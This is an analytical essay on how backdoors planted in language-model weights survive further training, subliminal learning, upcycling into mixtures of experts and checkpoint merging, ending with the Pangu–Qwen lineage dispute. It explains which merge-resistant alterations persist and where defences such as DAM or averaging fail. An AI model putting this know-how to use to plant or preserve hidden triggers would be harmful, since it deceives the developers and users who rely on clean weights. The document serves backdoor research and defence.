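For V3.2's main stage, $D$ is $15{,}000 \times 7.3\times10^{-6}$, or about 0.11. The supervised fine-tuning by Hu and colleagues made five passes through about 144,000 examples in batches of 64, or roughly 11,000 steps if each example takes one slot in a batch. The learning rate peaked at $4\times10^{-5}$ and averaged about half that, so $D$ is about 0.22. By this measure, the weights could move farther in the small experiment than in DeepSeek's run of nearly a trillion tokens.

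The experiments in the table don't cover heavier retraining. Fifteen trillion tokens, the amount Moonshot added to Kimi K2, would give a $D$ of about 54 at the peak learning rate and batch size that DeepSeek used for V4-Flash, far above that of any experiment in the table. The comparison is crude, because the models differ enormously in size and because large batches give steadier update directions, so more of the possible movement adds up instead of canceling out.

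A full successor run could therefore erase more than these experiments suggest. Two billion tokens exercise only part of what a model can do, and an effect that seems to fade slowly over 1,000 steps may still disappear over 100,000. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) offers some support from a run of 210 billion tokens, in which benchmark questions and their answers were scattered through the training data of a model with about 1.5 billion weights. At the end of the run, questions that had appeared four times raised the model's score on them by only about one percentage point, and the model had forgotten much of its initial gain. Questions that had appeared 144 times still gave it an advantage of 19 points. Because the inserted questions kept arriving throughout the run, the study measured forgetting rather than survival under clean training.

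A successor run could also erase less of the alteration than these experiments did, because replayed data and low learning rates limit how far the weights move. Hu and colleagues found that persistence rose with model size, and this trend might continue in frontier models, which have hundreds of times as many weights as the models tested. They add that nobody knows how mid-training affects poisoning.

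### How far an alteration could travel over several steps

Suppose each reuse of a checkpoint keeps a share $r$ of the attack success rate. Starting from $A_0$, the rate after $n$ steps is

$$A_n = A_0\,r^n .$$

Google declares five steps between Gemini 3 Pro and 3.8 Flash. If each step kept nine tenths of the previous rate, $0.9^5 = 59\%$ of the original rate would remain after all five. If each kept half, $0.5^5 = 3\%$ would remain. Modest differences in $r$, the fraction kept at each step, therefore determine whether an alteration lasts through a whole product line or disappears partway.

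The formula is useful for seeing that sensitivity and for little else. It assumes that each step removes a fresh, independent share of what is left. If every step resembles the last, weights that one round of training barely touches may be barely touched again in the next. Imagine that half of an alteration sits in weights that keep 95% of it at each step, and half in weights that keep 5%. The first step keeps 50% overall, so the simple formula predicts 3% after five. The actual figure would be

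$$\tfrac12(0.95)^5 + \tfrac12(0.05)^5 \approx 39\%.$$

Whenever retention varies between parts of the network in this way, the simple formula gives too low an answer after the first step. The robot-control result suggests that retention varies a lot. A logarithmic decline, like the one in Pythia, has a similar effect, because the same amount of training removes less later on than it did earlier.

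A behaviour can also vanish suddenly. Suppose the trace in the weights starts at strength 1 and loses a tenth of its remaining strength at each step, and the behaviour appears only while the strength is above 0.7. After three steps the strength is 0.73 and the tester still sees the behaviour. After the fourth it is 0.66 and the behaviour is gone, which the tester could not have predicted from the first three results. Boisvert and colleagues saw a similar jump while planting a behaviour, when a small increase in the number of poisoned examples raised the attack success rate from about 1% to 97%. It is only a guess that removal is as abrupt.

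$r$ can also exceed one. In Hu and colleagues' four-billion-weight model, supervised fine-tuning multiplied the rate per attempt by almost 13. An alteration that appears inactive in one release could in principle become active again in a later one if new training restores the conditions in which it works.

### Traits that pass through a model's outputs

The animal-preference experiment that linked GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 showed that behaviour can pass between models through outputs as well as through copied weights. Cloud and colleagues, who named this subliminal learning in 2025, found that it worked mainly when teacher and student shared a starting model.

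Their theory explains why a shared start would help. A simplified version goes as follows. Let both models start from weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's trait be a small change $\delta$ to them. Write $f(\theta)$ for a model's outputs on the training inputs and $J$ for the matrix that describes how those outputs respond to small changes in the weights near $\theta_0$. A student that takes one step of size $\eta$ towards matching the teacher's outputs changes its weights by

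$$\Delta = \eta J^{\top}\big(f(\theta_0+\delta)-f(\theta_0)\big) \approx \eta J^{\top}J\,\delta .$$

The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is then

$$\delta\cdot\Delta \approx \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0 .$$

So the student moves partly toward the teacher, or at worst not toward it at all, whatever the training data is about. This guarantee no longer holds if the student starts from other weights, because the differences between the two models' outputs are then mostly unrelated to the trait.

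The formula also suggests that a student is less likely to pick up a hidden trigger than a general preference, such as a liking for owls. A well-hidden alteration hardly affects the outputs when the trigger is absent, so $J\delta$ is close to zero on ordinary inputs and training moves the student little towards the alteration. A liking for owls affects a model's outputs more widely.

Work from 2026 disputes how much shared starting weights matter. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect comes from low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers often train in place of the full model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) contradicts this. In its experiments on base models, including Pythia, transfer occurred without adapters, and also between models that differed in initial weights, pretraining data, size and architecture.

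If that result holds, a trait can pass from one lineage to another through training data alone, and training a new model from scratch offers less protection if it learns from an old model's text. The result also weakens the trait-transfer evidence that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 share a base. Some of that evidence remains, because a shared base still explains well why preferences transferred between those two models but not between most other pairs. Even if transfer doesn't require shared starting weights, they could still make it stronger or more reliable.

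*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often become more likely to show either the teacher's trait or a related one, so testing only for the original preference could miss part of the transfer.

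## Upcycling: copying a dense model into a mixture of experts

Upcycling turns a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, into a mixture of experts. The architecture therefore changes too, whereas the altered model in the survival experiments kept its architecture while it trained on clean data.

### The method and its cost

In each layer of a dense language model, a feed-forward block follows the attention step and processes each token separately. In *Sparse Upcycling*, Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022) copied the attention weights and embeddings unchanged. In alternate layers of their language models, they replaced the feed-forward block with 32 exact copies of it, called experts. They put a router with random weights in front of the experts and continued pretraining with the original batch size and learning rate schedule.

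The experts start out identical, but the router sends them different tokens, so they gradually diverge during training. Only a few experts process each token, so the model can grow much larger without a proportional increase in computation per token. The team's largest language model grew from 2.85 billion weights to 26 billion.

Komatsuzaki and colleagues also trained a mixture of experts from random weights. It needed about 120% of the dense model's original training compute to catch up with the upcycled model. With less compute than that, upcycling the existing checkpoint worked better.

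Two years later, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, got a much less favourable result. They took a model with about a billion weights that had trained on 2 trillion tokens, upcycled it into eight experts with two active per token, and trained it on 610 billion more tokens. A model with the same architecture that started from random weights caught up after about 500 billion tokens, 25% of the number used to train the dense model, and began to pull ahead at around 600 billion. Both runs used some settings that the team later found unstable, so the exact crossing point is uncertain.

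The two teams used different kinds of model and router, which may explain part of the gap. Muennighoff and colleagues also suspect that their dense model had trained for so long that its weights had little room left to improve. Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, found a pattern that supports this. If a dense model trains on $D_1$ tokens and the upcycled model on $D_2$ more, the prediction error $L$ roughly follows

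$$L = A\,D_1^{-\alpha_1}\,D_2^{-\alpha_2+\alpha_3\log D_1}+E,$$

where the other symbols are positive constants. A larger $D_1$ gives the upcycled model a better start but makes its error fall more slowly afterwards. In their fit, the exponent on $D_2$ is always smaller than 0.085, compared with 0.161 for a mixture trained from scratch.

Liew and colleagues think that copies of a heavily trained block are hard to specialise because they are already close to the best that a single block can do. If so, copies of an altered block might also stay alike for longer when the dense model was heavily trained. But the fit describes prediction error, and the team says the mechanism still lacks a theoretical explanation.

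### A planted response at the first step

Let $f(x)$ be the old feed-forward block's output for a token $x$. After upcycling, the router chooses a set $S$ of experts and adds up their outputs $E_i(x)$ with weights $p_i$. If every expert is a copy of $f$ and the weights sum to 1, then

$$\sum_{i\in S} p_i\,E_i(x) = f(x)\sum_{i\in S}p_i = f(x).$$

Komatsuzaki and colleagues give an example in which three experts receive router weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Dividing each by their total of 0.6 gives 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Now suppose the cooking assistant has an altered block, in which one output number rises to 12 on the word "marmalade" and pushes the model towards a rhyming couplet. Each expert is a copy of that block and also produces 12, so the three contribute 6, 4 and 2, which add up to 12. Any other choice of experts would give the same total, so it doesn't matter that the router is still random.

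If this holds in every converted layer, the new model computes exactly what the old one did. An attack that succeeded 94% of the time before the conversion would still succeed 94% of the time at the first training step. The same would be true after OpenAI's enlargement of its Dota network, which also preserved the network's outputs exactly.

Some routers break the equality for individual tokens. In part of Komatsuzaki and colleagues' language model, each expert picks the tokens it processes, and some tokens get no expert. The layer produces no feed-forward output for those tokens, so any planted response in that output is missing too.

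### Router weights that do not sum to 1

Many routers assign a probability to every expert, keep the highest few and don't rescale them. With eight experts and a new random router, the two chosen experts each have a weight of roughly 1/8, so the layer produces about

$$\left(\tfrac18+\tfrac18\right)f(x) = \tfrac14 f(x).$$

This shrinks both the planted response and the block's ordinary output. The attack success rate won't necessarily fall to a quarter, because the later layers respond to the weaker signal in complicated ways. The rate could drop to zero because the model is temporarily broken, then recover as training restores the scale. A test immediately after conversion could therefore miss an alteration still in the weights, much as testing only the base model would have in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

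Developers have a reason to accept this disruption. When Komatsuzaki and colleagues rescaled the router weights to sum to 1, their language model scored slightly lower after fine-tuning, at 78.8% instead of 79.3%. *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (He, Khattar and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2024) reports consistently better results from a router that keeps the original probabilities.

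He and colleagues make up for the lost scale by enlarging the weights inside each expert. In the type of block used in their 15-billion-weight model, multiplying both the input and output weights by $c$ multiplies the output by $c^3$. If the output has shrunk to one quarter, restoring it requires a $c$ of $\sqrt[3]{4}$, about 1.59. The correction is approximate because a random router's probabilities aren't exactly equal, but it brings the planted response, along with everything else, close to its old strength.

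### Alterations copied once and alterations copied many times

In the usual method, the new model has only one copy of each attention weight and embedding, and every token still passes through them, so further training on any token can change an alteration there. An alteration in a converted feed-forward block starts out in every expert of that layer, so removing it by editing the weights after conversion requires editing every expert.

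Each copy also receives less training. With two of eight experts active and the load evenly spread, each expert processes a quarter of the tokens. In Muennighoff and colleagues' run, that was about 150 billion of the 610 billion tokens, while the attention weights trained on all of them. Less training per copy might help a planted response last, but He and colleagues expect each expert's updates to be noisier because they average over fewer tokens, and noise could damage the response. The studies don't show which effect is larger.

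Ordinary training usually changes all parts of a model, so its effects would be in both the weights that upcycling duplicates and those it keeps as single copies. The distinction matters more for someone who edits particular weights directly. Whether such an edit is duplicated depends partly on which layers the developer converts. Komatsuzaki and colleagues, for example, left half of the feed-forward blocks as single copies.

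In one variant, the attention weights become experts too. Zhang, Gritsch and colleagues (2024), in *BAM! Just Like That*, made copies of a dense model, trained them separately on code, law and mathematics, and combined them with the original into a mixture of four. A change in the original would have reached all four feed-forward experts and all four attention experts, while a change made only in training the law model would have reached one of each. The router sends each token to one feed-forward expert, so an altered feed-forward expert would act on only some tokens. Every token passes through all the attention experts with varying weights, so an altered attention expert would have at least a small influence on every token. An earlier method, Branch-Train-MiX, instead averages the attention weights of the separately trained models, so it is partly a form of merging.

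### How far the experts move during training

He and colleagues upcycled a two-billion-weight model, trained it on 110 billion tokens, and measured how similar the experts remained to the block they were copied from. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. When they held the learning rate at its lowest value from pretraining, the similarity stayed close to 1. When they raised the rate again at the start and then gradually lowered it, the similarity fell to between 0.6 and 0.7.

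A similarity of 0.65 is a substantial change. If an expert's weights $w'$ have the same overall size as the old weights $w$, then

$$w' = 0.65\,w + 0.76\,v,$$

where $v$ is equally large and points in an unrelated direction. The new part is larger than what is left of the old one. This measures only the weights' values, not whether a planted response would still work.

The low learning rate gave better results at first, but the model soon stopped improving and the higher rate overtook it. A developer upcycling a model therefore has reason to choose the higher rate, which changes the copied weights more.

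Once the experts differ, a planted response can survive in some and fade in others. Suppose two of eight experts still produce it and the router picks two experts for each token. Random routing would send a trigger token to at least one of those two experts 46% of the time, since 13 of the 28 possible pairs include one or both. But a trained router is consistent, so it could send the trigger to one of them almost every time in one kind of request and almost never in another.

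### Splitting and changing the copies

Plain copying makes all the experts identical, so researchers have tried many ways to make them differ from the start. These methods vary widely in how much of the original block's output they preserve.

| Variant | What each routed expert receives | Output at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| Granular upcycling | One piece of the old block | About $f(x)$, with a paired router and rescaled weights |
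| Noise | The whole block with random changes to some weights | $f(x)$ with some distortion |
| Partial re-initialisation | The block with some units replaced by random ones | Part of $f(x)$ plus random output |
| SPRI | A small correction, alongside a full copy that all tokens use | Very close to $f(x)$ |
| Random experts | Nothing | Unrelated to $f(x)$ |

Granular upcycling suits newer mixtures, which have many small experts. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes the company's software for training large models, which includes this method. In the simplest case, the developer splits the old block into two pieces, so that $f = a + b$, and makes two copies of each, giving four experts. To reproduce the old output, the router has to choose one $a$ and one $b$. If it chose two of the four experts at random, it would pick two copies of the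 same piece a third of the time. A planted response stored entirely in $b$ would then either disappear or double in strength.

NVIDIA avoids this by giving the router identical weights for the first $a$ and the first $b$, and again for the second pair, so that it always picks a complete block. The pairing matters far more in larger models. He and colleagues split a block into eight pieces with eight copies of each and sent every token to eight of the 64 experts. A random choice would include exactly one copy of every piece with probability

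$$\frac{8^8}{\binom{64}{8}} \approx 0.4\%.$$

Without the pairing and rescaling, the model's error was very high and never returned to its original level. Using both keeps a planted response nearly intact at the start of training, but training can change the router's weights, so the pairing may not last.

Partial re-initialisation does more damage to the old block. In the Drop-Upcycling method, the developer picks some of the block's internal units separately for each expert and replaces their weights with random values. Suppose eight experts each lose a random half of their units. A planted response that depends on a single unit would have only about a 0.4% chance ($0.5^8$) of disappearing from all eight, and on average four experts would keep it. If the response needs ten particular units, a given expert has about a 0.1% chance ($0.5^{10}$) of keeping them all. The method could therefore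 preserve an alteration concentrated in a few units but destroy one spread across many, although many alterations would probably degrade gradually as units are lost.

*SPRI* (Shan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach, keeping a full copy of the old block as a shared expert that processes every token. It splits the block's output weights into components using singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simpler ones, and gives different components to different groups of routed experts. It scales these components down to a thousandth of their original size, so the layer starts as the old block plus a tiny correction.

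The team measured how far each method moved the output probabilities from the dense model's, with 0 meaning identical. The distance was 0.12 for SPRI, 1.64 for plain copying and for noise, and 4.93 for Drop-Upcycling. The team appears to have taken these measurements during training. It also used ordinary speech-translation examples, so the results give no direct evidence about triggers.

The figure of 1.64 for plain copying probably arises because the converted layers start by outputting $2f(x)$. Shan and colleagues gave every method the same shared expert, and their router weights sum to 1, so with plain copying the routed experts together produce $f(x)$ and the shared expert adds another $f(x)$. Designs without a shared expert would not have this problem.

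SPRI also gave the best translations, followed by ordinary fine-tuning of the dense model and then the other upcycling methods. The test used a small speech model and little data, but in that setting, staying close to the old model improved quality. The same closeness would also preserve an alteration in the old model.

Komatsuzaki and colleagues also tried giving the experts random weights instead of copied ones. This removes everything stored in the converted feed-forward blocks but keeps any alteration to the attention weights, embeddings and unconverted layers. The random experts did worse than copies after limited further training and caught up only when trained for longer.

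### Who has used upcycling

Muennighoff and colleagues list MiniCPM and Qwen2 among upcycled models, but note that their developers published few details. They describe Mistral AI's open model Mixtral only as "reportedly" upcycled. Liew and colleagues add Skywork-MoE. In another paper, He and colleagues also name DeepSeek, but the DeepSeek report they cite is listed elsewhere in their paper as describing a dense model, so it is poor evidence of upcycling.

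The largest well-documented test is by He and colleagues, who upcycled Nemotron-4 15B, a model already trained on 8 trillion tokens, and trained the result on 1 trillion more. It scored 67.6% on the knowledge test MMLU, compared with 65.3% for the dense model trained on the same extra data. The upcycled model also used more compute, because two full-size experts processed each token. A granular version that used about as much compute as the dense model scored 66.2%.

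Upcycling is much harder to find among the leading models of 2025 and 2026. Google says Gemini 3 Pro is not a modification of an earlier model, which seems to rule out upcycling, and DeepSeek describes V4.1-Flash as trained from scratch. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI disclose too little about their architectures and starting weights for outsiders to tell whether they used it.

A laboratory with a large budget has good reasons to avoid upcycling. In a test by Muennighoff and colleagues, a model trained from scratch caught up with an upcycled one after 500 billion tokens, and they planned to train OLMoE on 5 trillion. They also wanted to initialise the weights differently, which is impossible when copying a dense model that has already been trained. Liew and colleagues found that training a dense model just to upcycle it is worse than training the final model directly. A laboratory whose best older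 models are already mixtures may also have no strong dense model to copy.

Copying also seems to work less well with a very large number of experts. When He and colleagues upcycled their 15-billion-weight model, 256 experts did slightly worse than 64 or 128, perhaps because it is hard for so many copies to become different. Kimi K3 has 896 experts, far more than any of these.

The method makes more sense for a smaller developer who can download a good dense model and has a modest training budget. Komatsuzaki and colleagues started their larger language models from publicly released checkpoints, and Shan and colleagues used a small Qwen speech model. Developers who start this way also depend on weights whose training they did not control.

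### An experiment on a poisoned dense model

The upcycling studies above measure prediction error and performance on ordinary tasks. None reports planting a behaviour in the dense model before converting it. The algebra shows what happens at the first step, but the studies do not show how much of an alteration would survive hundreds of billions of tokens of further training.

A direct test could use a small open model and a harmless behaviour such as the rhyming couplet. Researchers would prepare three versions of the model, with the alteration only in the feed-forward blocks, only in the attention weights and embeddings, or throughout. They would upcycle each version by plain copying, granular splitting and partial re-initialisation, then train the results on clean text at a low and a raised learning rate.

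The essential comparison is with the same altered dense model trained on the same clean text without upcycling. If $A_{\text{up}}(t)$ and $A_{\text{dense}}(t)$ are the two attack success rates after $t$ tokens, the ratio

$$R(t) = \frac{A_{\text{up}}(t)}{A_{\text{dense}}(t)}$$

separates the effect of upcycling from the effect of further training. A ratio that stays near 1 would mean that upcycling carries an alteration about as well as ordinary continued pretraining does. An unaltered model that goes through the same conversion would show how often couplets appear by chance.

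The researchers would need to test the model immediately after conversion, at intervals during training and after post-training. They would also need several runs of each version, because results can vary widely with the random seed, as they did for Hu and colleagues. By recording which experts process the trigger and switching them off one at a time, the researchers could tell whether the response survives in all the copies or only in a few.

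## Merging checkpoints: when an alteration is diluted and when it is not

Merging combines several trained models (the parents) into one, usually without training the result. The parents nearly always descend from one earlier checkpoint, the common base, which tends to keep their internal units in the same order. Two networks that started from different random weights can do the same job with their units in different orders, so averaging unit 5 of one with an unrelated unit 5 of the other usually destroys what both units did.

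Write $\theta_{\text{base}}$ for the base's weights, $\theta_i$ for the weights of parent $i$, and $\lambda_i$ for the coefficient that sets how much that parent counts. Then

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{\text{base}}).$$

*BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to describe several merging methods. If every coefficient is $1/n$, the base terms cancel and the result is the plain average of the parents. Another popular method, task arithmetic, typically sets every coefficient to 0.3, however many parents there are. More elaborate methods choose a coefficient for each layer or first discard conflicting differences.

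### Who merges what

Some developers average checkpoints from a single run. Each batch pushes the weights in a slightly different direction, and averaging a few late checkpoints reduces this variation. The K2-Horizon team did this, and so did Meta at the end of Llama 3's pretraining, according to its 2024 technical report.

Other merges combine models from separate runs. During Llama 3's post-training, Meta averaged models trained on different data or with different settings, and Google's 2024 report on Gemma 2 describes a similar step. For Command A in 2025, Cohere trained specialist models for subjects such as code and mathematics, merged them, trained new specialists from the merged model, and merged those as well.

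In all these cases the company made the parents itself, but hobbyists and smaller firms often merge models that strangers have uploaded. *RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) mentions a Japanese mathematics model built from community models on Hugging Face. Research on altered parents mostly assumes this kind of merge, with one hostile contributor and a sound base. A laboratory that merges only its own models is at less risk from a hostile contributor than from an alteration that was already in the base when it trained the parents.

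### A quarter of the change or all of it

Take four parents with equal weight, and let $\tau_i$ be the change that clean training made to parent $i$ after it left the base. Suppose someone alters only the first parent, shifting its weights by an extra $d$. The average is

$$\theta_{\text{base}}+\tfrac14\big[(\tau_1+d)+\tau_2+\tau_3+\tau_4\big]=\theta_{\text{base}}+\tfrac14\sum_i\tau_i+\tfrac{d}{4}.$$

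Now suppose the alteration was already in the base. Every parent starts from $\theta_{\text{base}}+d$, and the average is

$$\tfrac14\sum_i(\theta_{\text{base}}+d+\tau_i)=\theta_{\text{base}}+d+\tfrac14\sum_i\tau_i.$$

The four quarters add up to the whole of $d$, so merging does not weaken it. Other coefficients give the same result, because the merging formula always includes the base in full.

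Only the parents' own training could have weakened $d$, and the merged model has the average of the amounts left in them. If training removed $d$ entirely from one of four parents and left it unchanged in the other three, the merged model has three quarters of it. Merging therefore dilutes a repair made in one branch, just as it dilutes an alteration made in one.

The same reasoning applies to checkpoints from a single run. If a developer averages four late checkpoints, an alteration that entered before the first is in all four and stays at full strength. An alteration that entered between the second and third is only in the last two, so averaging halves its strength.

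A second merge does not dilute a change further when all the models being merged were trained from the result of the first. If a four-way merge reduces a change to $d/4$ and a developer then trains four new specialists from the merged model, in the manner of Command A, all four start with $d/4$. Merging them leaves the change at $d/4$ instead of reducing it to $d/16$.

Adding more clean parents may not dilute the alteration either. Under task arithmetic with a fixed scaling coefficient of 0.3, a change $d$ in one parent's weights adds $0.3d$ to the merged model, however many parents are merged.

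### Why a quarter of the weight change is not a quarter of the behaviour

Take the rhyming cooking assistant again. Let $s$ be the margin by which its score for a couplet exceeds its score for a plain ending. If those are the only two options, the probability of a couplet is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

Suppose the unaltered model has $s=-4$, which gives a couplet about 2% of the time. An alteration that raises $s$ by 8 produces an attack success rate of 98%. A quarter of it raises $s$ by only 2, and the rate falls to 12%. A stronger alteration that raises $s$ by 24 has a rate of almost 100% on its own, and a quarter of it still gives 88%. A tester who saw only the two altered parents would find them nearly identical, yet one nearly disappears in the merge and the other survives. (The example assumes that the margin changes in proportion to the weights, which is only roughly true of real networks.)

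Merging disrupts long planted outputs more than short ones, because a language model writes one token at a time and a small early error can throw off everything after it. If a merged model gets each token of a planted 20-token sentence right with probability 0.9, it produces the whole sentence $0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$ of the time.

### Image classifiers with one altered parent

The BadMerging team merged six image classifiers, all fine-tuned from the same version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. One classifier had been altered to assign any picture with a small added patch to a chosen category. The team first tried four existing kinds of alteration. In the altered classifier alone, their attack success rates ranged from 89% to 100%. After merging, none exceeded 29% with any of five merging methods, and most were below 10%.

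Zhang, Chi and colleagues then tested an alteration designed to withstand merging. Its attack success rate stayed at 97 to 100%, although only one of the six parents carried it. In most tests it also worked more than 90% of the time on subjects contributed by the other, clean parents. The merged model's accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed within 0.2 percentage points of a clean merge, so routine accuracy tests would not have exposed the alteration. Going from two parents to eight lowered the attack success rate only from 100% to 93%, as expected with the fixed coefficient of 0.3, which does not shrink as parents are added.

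A smaller coefficient made a difference. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) merged one altered image classifier with nine clean ones trained for the same task, giving each a coefficient of 0.1. An ordinary alteration succeeded 0.2 to 0.3% of the time. The BadMerging alteration, although it was designed for merging, succeeded only 27% of the time on one collection of pictures, compared with 84% on another. A strengthened version reached 97% and almost 100%. In a separate test, the team added increasing amounts of an alteration's weight change to a clean model. The success rate rose sharply instead of proportionally, as in the couplet example.

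Part of this resilience came from the base, where nobody had planted anything. Pawlak and colleagues point out that BadMerging's triggers exploit a weakness CLIP already has, so such triggers can work even when every parent is clean. The BadMerging team also tested a trigger of this kind without planting the response. It succeeded at most 6% of the time on the contributed classifier alone, but between 11% and 52% of the time after merging. Fine-tuning had apparently suppressed the weakness in that classifier, and merging brought some of it back by moving the weights closer to the base. The algebra predicts that merging would also partly undo a repair made in one branch.

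Ordinary alterations do not always fade. In *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024) merged six image classifiers, two of which carried an alteration not designed for merging. The table gives attack success rates for both affected tasks and for one task with a clean parent. The last column is for the team's own defence, DAM.

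| Task | Unaltered model alone | Altered model alone | Plain average of six | DAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial scenes, altered parent | 42% | 98% | 86% | 43% |
| Satellite land use, altered parent | 24% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| House numbers, clean parent | 36% | Not used | 73% | 47% |

Each parent made up only a sixth of the merge, yet averaging barely reduced the rate on the first task and did not reduce it at all on the second. On house numbers the rate was twice the clean parent's, so the planted behaviour had spread to a task whose contributor had supplied an unaltered model. The unaltered models' high rates suggest that these triggers, too, exploit something the base model already responds to. The merge also contained more altered material than those in the BadMerging tests, because two of its parents were altered.

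### Language models

RogueMerge extends the comparison to models that write text. The main tests merged four specialists made from Llama 3 8B, one each for following instructions, mathematics, multilingual questions and medicine. An alteration installed by ordinary fine-tuning made the instruction-following specialist produce a fixed piece of text in response to a trigger 100% of the time. After merging, the rate was 0% with all four methods in the main comparison. An alteration designed for merging kept a rate of 99 to 100%, or 73 to 89% when the base model was Qwen 2.5 7B.

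Ordinary alterations thus vanished more completely than in most of the image tests, probably partly because the test required the exact text, so even a small error counted as a failure. That strictness may also explain a disagreement about an earlier method called Merge Hijacking. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) reports high attack success rates for it, while RogueMerge reports 0% after merging. According to Zhang, He and colleagues, earlier work dealt with classification, where a model only has to choose a label. They also had to adapt other teams' methods to their own tests, and researchers have less reason to optimize a rival method than their own.

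As with the image models, ordinary quality tests did not reveal the alteration. The merge with the altered parent averaged 132% of the base model's score on the merged tasks, compared with 123% for a clean merge.

The attack success rate was still 84% when the clean parents came from a further-pretrained version of Llama 3 and the altered parent came from the original, compared with 99% when the bases matched. A developer tracing a merged model's lineage therefore can't rule out a parent just because it branched off at a different checkpoint.

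A merged model needs its own tests, whatever the results of testing its parents separately. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an alteration that never appeared in the altered parent alone but succeeded 86 to 96% of the time after merging. An existing detector did find it in the merged model.

### Merging as a defence

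A developer might merge a suspect model with others to dilute any alteration it contains. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) proposes this, mainly by plain averaging. The method can work even if the other models are also altered, as long as their alterations are different. Averaging four models with unrelated alterations leaves a quarter of each alteration, but if all four have the same alteration, the average keeps it in full.

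Yang and colleagues compared this kind of averaging with DAM. They merged an altered and a clean classifier for each of two tasks with one clean classifier for each of four other tasks. Averaging left a mean attack success rate of 29.5% across the six tasks, and DAM left 24.5%. Both look good next to the 24.8% rate of separate unaltered models, but four of the six tasks had only clean parents, so the mean could conceal a much higher rate on the other two.

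DAM is designed to find the altered weights. For each task, it computes a small change to the input that stands in for the unknown trigger, then uses it to look for the weights most responsible for the model's reaction. It resets those weights to the base's values and merges the rest. In the six-parent experiment, this lowered the rate on aerial scenes to the level of an unaltered model. The rate on satellite land use stayed at 86%, compared with 24% for the unaltered model, so the method had missed much of that alteration. The team reports that the method lowers accuracy by about 1%.

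Pawlak and colleagues propose that the defender train a known, simple trigger into a model, calculate how the weights changed, and subtract that change from the merged model, hoping that the unknown alteration resembles it. This lowered one of the two BadMerging rates from 27% to between 17% and 21%, and the other from 84% to about 66%. It did much less against the strengthened version, where the lower rate fell from 97% to 89% at best and the other stayed above 99%.

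For language models, Zhang, He and colleagues tried limiting how far any parent could differ from the base model. A strict enough limit removed the planted behaviour altogether, but it reduced the merged model's performance on ordinary tasks by about 20%. A looser limit left an attack success rate of around 40% and still reduced performance by about 10%. Fine-tuning the altered parent on clean data before merging had little effect on the triggered behaviour, while distillation from a smaller model lowered the attack success rate from 99% to 60%. Developers have little incentive to apply the strict limit, because they can see the loss of quality immediately but may never learn that there was an alteration to remove.

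### When every parent has the alteration

None of these experiments alters the base and then trains the parents from it, although that case is the most relevant to a laboratory that merges its own models. The defences' effect there has to be inferred from how they work.

Averaging would leave the alteration at full strength, apart from whatever the parents' own training had removed. DAM would reset suspicious weights to the base's values, which are the altered ones. If one parent's training had repaired some of those weights, the reset could undo the repair. A limit on differences from the base would also miss the alteration, because an inherited alteration isn't a difference from the base. Subtraction doesn't assume the base is clean, so it might still help, but only to the extent that the unknown alteration resembled the known one.

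A clean model to average with is hard to find because it must be similar enough to the suspect model for merging to work, and the most similar models are its siblings, which inherited the same altered base. A model from an unrelated lineage would be free of the alteration but would probably not merge well. The best candidate is a checkpoint from the same run saved before the alteration entered. However, a developer who knew which checkpoint that was could remove the alteration entirely by training again from it, whereas an equal average would leave half the alteration in place.

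## The Pangu and Qwen dispute: showing that one model descends from another

On 30 June 2025 the Chinese technology company Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. On 4 July a little-known group called HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub claiming that Huawei had upcycled the model from Qwen2.5-14B, an open dense model made by Alibaba. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). If HonestAGI was right, Pangu's users had unknowingly inherited whatever was in Qwen's weights.

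### What HonestAGI measured

Each attention layer of a language model contains four large matrices, called Q, K, V and O. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, measured how widely the numbers in each matrix are spread, using the standard deviation $\sigma$. Doing this layer by layer gives one curve per matrix type, and the similarity of models A and B is the correlation between their curves:

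$$\rho = \operatorname{corr}\big((\sigma_{A,1},\dots,\sigma_{A,L}),\ (\sigma_{B,1},\dots,\sigma_{B,L})\big).$$

They chose attention matrices because upcycling usually leaves them in place. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, averaging 0.927. Most pairs among twelve models from several developers had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. Pangu's curves for the feed-forward blocks also closely matched Qwen's.

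Critics objected that unrelated models can score high too. HonestAGI's online reply, *LLM Fingerprint*, concedes that some other models overlap in V and O, but argues that Pangu matches Qwen in too many places for coincidence. Pangu also scored highest in V and O. Without them, its average falls to 0.90, and Yoon and colleagues report correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, which they attribute to shared infrastructure and methods.

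A correlation between two smooth curves is also easy to overrate. If the spread rises steadily with depth in both models, the correlation is close to 1 whether or not they share weights.

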